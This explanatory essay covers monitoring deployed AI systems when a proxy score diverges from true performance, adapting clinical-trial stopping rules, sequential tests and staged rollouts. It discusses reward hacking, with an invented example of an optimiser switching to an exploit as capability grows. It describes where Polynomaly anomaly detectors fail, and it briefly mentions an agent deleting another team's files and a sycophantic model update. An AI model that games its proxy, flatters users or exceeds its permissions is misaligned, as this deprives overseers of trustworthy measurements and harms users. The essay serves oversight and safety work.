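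A treatment can be futile without being demonstrably harmful. In a trial of the heart-failure drug vesnarinone, more patients were dying on the drug, and the results crossed the futility boundary but not the harm boundary. The committee let the trial continue because the drug seemed to improve patients' quality of life. By contrast, researchers stopped a trial of the heart drug d-sotalol early for harm, when 5.0 percent of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1 percent on placebo (Lane and Tinker, 2017, *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*).

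Committees usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, according to the law firm King & Spalding's summary of the FDA draft. *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* (Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues, 2016) calls this prudent but warns that extreme early results tend to shrink as more patients enrol. Wrongly declaring a good treatment harmful also deprives future patients of it.

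### When the proxy has stopped being informative

A monitor for decoupling can apply the futility test. Suppose a team plans eight rounds of optimisation and hopes to raise the true score by 4 points. After four rounds the proxy has risen steeply, but the interval for the true-score change is −1 to +1. To reach the target, the last four rounds would have to add at least 3 points, three times the most that the first four plausibly added.

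The team should stop optimising against that proxy and repair or replace it, for example by collecting fresh human comparisons of the system's recent outputs. Until then, the proxy's rise should not count as evidence in a launch decision. Limiting divergence based on the amount of preference data may help prevent the next plateau. Rolling back is optional because users have lost nothing.

A flawed measurement can make an effective treatment look futile. Ellenberg and Shaw describe a lung-cancer trial that stopped when conditional power was about 10 percent, based on the investigators' judgements of whether the disease had progressed. A central committee's assessments and further follow-up later showed a significant benefit. A team that finds a plateau using an AI judge should therefore have experts relabel a sample before abandoning the proxy. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* adds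 that a finding of futility may reflect an inadequate trial design rather than a failed treatment.

### Checking every day without multiplying false alarms

A monitor for reversal has to check often, but ordinary statistical tests are designed to be run once, and each further check raises the chance of mistaking noise for a fall. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions of a program and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, each with a nominal 5 percent error rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while a sequential test raised none.

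Sequential tests stay valid because they divide the total allowed chance of a false alarm among all the checks. In a simple version that Lindon and colleagues describe, the nth check gets a share proportional to 1/n². If the total is 5 percent, the first check gets 3.0 percent, the second 0.76 percent and the third 0.34 percent. The shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however long the monitoring continues. The same method gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value.

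This freedom requires more data. Lindon and colleagues use a tighter formula, but after 1,000 observations its margin on the share of values below any given level is still 8.7 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a single check. Matching the single check's precision takes about four times as many observations. In return, the test can stop as soon as a large fall becomes clear. At Netflix, it took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly and 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some from playing. The company's earlier approach would have needed 30 minutes or more.

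Netflix's software logs these events automatically, whereas the true score of an AI system usually needs human labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small supply of labels with an AI judge. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = judge's rate on unlabelled outputs + (true rate − judge's rate) on labelled outputs.

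If the judge reports an 8 percent error rate on both sets and people find 13 percent in the labelled set, the corrected estimate is 13 percent. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, even if the judge is poor, but a better judge gives a more precise estimate.

The test of the method used a 2-billion-parameter question-answering model, with one human label and 15 judged outputs at each step. From step 200, the test included questions that the model could not answer. The model's average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with about 530 using human labels alone. The choice of judge made a larger difference. When the method adjusted its reliance on the judge, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with the strongest.

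Averaging over the whole deployment causes part of any such delay. If a system works well for 100 days and then loses 10 points, its average since launch does not fall by 5 points until day 200. Restarting the average at each release avoids this.

Zhang and colleagues also compare the system's error rate with its earlier rate, so harder questions alone can trigger the alarm, as they did in the experiment. Such an alarm is useful, but without a live group still on the earlier version, it does not show whether an update raised the error rate.

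*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports more encouraging results from another sequential monitor, run on replays of a small Qwen model answering multiple-choice questions. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift, and in none of the other 240 runs. The benchmark comes with an answer key, which most deployed systems lack. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem as a trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting a change.

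### Two thresholds and six positions

An operator who sets two thresholds before release can use one measurement to decide whether a fall in real performance is tolerable and whether a gain justifies more optimisation. In this invented example, the operator will tolerate a fall of up to 3 points and needs a gain of at least 2 points to continue optimising. The proxy has risen in every row, and the intervals are for the difference in real performance between the new version and a live group still on the old one.

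| Interval for the true-score change | Position | Release | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 to +7 | above both thresholds | widen | continue |
| −2 to +1 | between them | keep or withdraw on other grounds | stop and repair the proxy |
| −9 to −4 | below both | roll back | stop and look for the exploit |
| −1 to +5 | across the gain threshold | widen | pause until the interval narrows |
| −6 to 0 | across the harm threshold | hold at the present share | stop |
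| −6 to +5 | across both | hold at the present share | pause until the interval narrows |

The interval from −6 to 0 resembles the vesnarinone results. It rules out a worthwhile gain but does not yet establish a harmful fall. Further optimisation against this proxy is therefore futile, and the operator can stop training immediately while continuing to measure the released system.

The operator can use a lower confidence level at the harm threshold, so that a rollback requires less evidence than a claim of improvement. The operator also has to fix that level in advance, because otherwise someone who wants to keep the update can always ask for another week of data.

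Some harms can be detected without an average. The FDA draft distinguishes events whose cause may be clear from a single case, such as certain rare blood disorders, from events like heart attacks, which older patients would suffer anyway and which require a comparison between groups. Similarly, an operator should halt an agent immediately if its log shows it deleting another team's files, but slightly worse advice will show up only in such a comparison.

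### Limited exposure and a tested rollback

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the old version succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and the team labels 500 outputs a day from each version. If the sequential interval is twice as wide as an ordinary one, the team will typically need about 3,000 labels per version, or six days of labeling, to establish the 8-point fall. Rollback takes another day. Over those seven days, the update causes 28,000 extra failures if the new version handles 5 percent of tasks, and 280,000 if it handles 50 percent.

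The alarm comes on the same day in both cases, because the supply of labels limits how quickly a problem can be detected. Sending more tasks to the new version causes more harm without adding information about the average. It helps only to catch failures so rare that a small share of traffic might not include any.

Airbnb automates an early stage of this process. Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, describe a controller that exposes users to a change in stages during its first 24 hours. It shuts the experiment down if a metric drops by more than 20 percent with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less. They report that it helped prevent dozens of incidents. But a fall from 60 to 52 percent is a relative drop of only 13 percent, so the controller would not stop the experiment. A threshold like this catches large failures quickly, but catching smaller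 ones still requires labelled samples.

The rule for moving to the next stage matters as much as the rule for stopping. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a process in which the rollout continues if the sequential test detects no significant difference. A stage with very little data would nearly always pass. Where a reversal would do serious harm, the operator should widen exposure only when the interval excludes the harm threshold.

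Keeping a live comparison group also keeps the old version running, which makes a rollback easier. But an old version that serves 5 percent of users may not be able to serve everyone or read data the new version has created, so the team should rehearse the switch and time it. A rollback also can't recall messages an agent has sent or restore every file it has deleted, so agents that can take such actions need smaller first stages.

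### Why earlier trends give no warning

Pan and colleagues argue that extrapolating trends from earlier versions is not enough to predict a reversal, because four of the five falls in their simulations came abruptly as policies grew. An invented example shows how this can happen. Let c be a system's capability. An honest strategy earns 50 + 2c on the proxy and 50 + c on the true score. An exploit earns 20 + 5c on the proxy, but only 10 on the true score.

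Below c = 10, the honest strategy scores higher on the proxy, so the optimiser uses it and the true score climbs steadily towards 60. Above c = 10, the exploit scores higher on the proxy and the true score drops to 10. Measurements taken below c = 10 all describe the honest strategy, so taking more of them would make the upward trend look more certain without giving any information about the exploit.

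Pan and colleagues therefore proposed an anomaly-detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy that people have verified as acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. One of the researchers labelled the policies by true reward and made the task easier by leaving out the ambiguous ones.

The detectors run the unknown policy and repeatedly compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. They measure the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance, then take the average or the range over the run. The table shows the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

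| Task | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
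| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

On every task, at least one detector reaches 71 percent or more, but each detector falls below 60 percent on at least one task, so a developer facing a new exploit would not know which to trust. False alarms are also a problem. Pan and colleagues report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of problematic policies caught. On the first task, all three detectors score 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging every policy.

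The method also measures only how different a policy is, and a much better policy would be different too, so the method cannot justify a rollback by itself. Because it needs no true-score labels, developers can use it to decide which versions to label first. If they train the system to satisfy a monitor, that monitor becomes another proxy, and Pan and colleagues warn that it would then have to withstand optimisation.

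### How many alarms are too many

There is a good case for treating every gap between the proxy and the true score as a possible fall below baseline. The proxy looks the same in both patterns, a fall can come without warning, and it does more harm each day the response is delayed. If the gap turns out to be a harmless plateau, measuring it a second time only uses extra labels.

The objection is that most gaps are probably harmless slowdowns and that false alarms do damage. Lindon and colleagues found that developers lose trust in a test that keeps raising false alarms, and waste time searching for faults that do not exist. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of harmful updates and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Then 64 percent of its alarms are real if one update in ten is harmful, but only 14 percent are if one in 100 is.

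Requiring proof of safety on many measures makes this worse. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe a decision rule at Spotify that includes guardrail metrics, each of which must be shown not to have fallen by more than a set margin. They show that such a rule needs more statistical power but not a stricter significance level. If a harmless update has an 80 percent chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten only 11 percent of the time. Raising each chance to 98 percent guarantees at least an 80 percent chance of passing all ten, but takes about 2.2 times as much data per guardrail.

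Industry figures do not show how many alarms are false. InfoQ (2021) reports that Airbnb's guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month and that reviewers stopped about five. The other 20 may have been false alarms, or real losses that the reviewers accepted. *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026) attributes the rollbacks to regressions that guardrails detected. Later in the article, the same 42 percent also includes features that merely failed to improve their target, so the figure combines harmful features with ineffective ones.

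The disagreement mostly disappears if the monitoring system can choose between different responses. Suppose a missed reversal causes a loss L, an unnecessary response causes a loss F, and a response made in time prevents all of L. Responding is then worthwhile when the chance of a reversal exceeds F/(F + L). For extra labelling, F is small. If L is 1,000 times F, labelling is worthwhile when the chance exceeds about 0.1 percent. F is much larger for withdrawing an update that may be good, and if L is only three times F, the chance must exceed 25 percent. Every unexplained gap therefore justifies more measurement, but a rollback requires a crossed harm threshold or clear evidence of a serious incident.

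### While the verdict is undetermined

A team without a verdict should hold the new version at its present share of users, pause optimisation and leave the proxy out of any claim that the system has improved. What it does next depends on what is missing:

- If the interval is too wide, the team needs more labels.
- If there is no baseline because everyone already has the update, it can return a random share of users to the earlier version. If that version no longer exists, the team should at least preserve the current one for the next comparison.
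- If there is no true score, waiting will not help. The volunteer phase that OpenAI promised after its sycophantic update limits exposure, but someone still has to decide what to measure.

Holding also needs a deadline, which the team can base on the worst plausible harm. With an interval of −6 to +5 points and 50,000 tasks a day on the new version, the update could be causing up to 3,000 extra failures a day. If the team will accept at most 30,000 extra failures, it can hold for ten days. If the interval still includes falls of more than 3 points by then, the team should return those users to the earlier version, unless that version has a known defect, such as a security hole, that is worse than the suspected fall.
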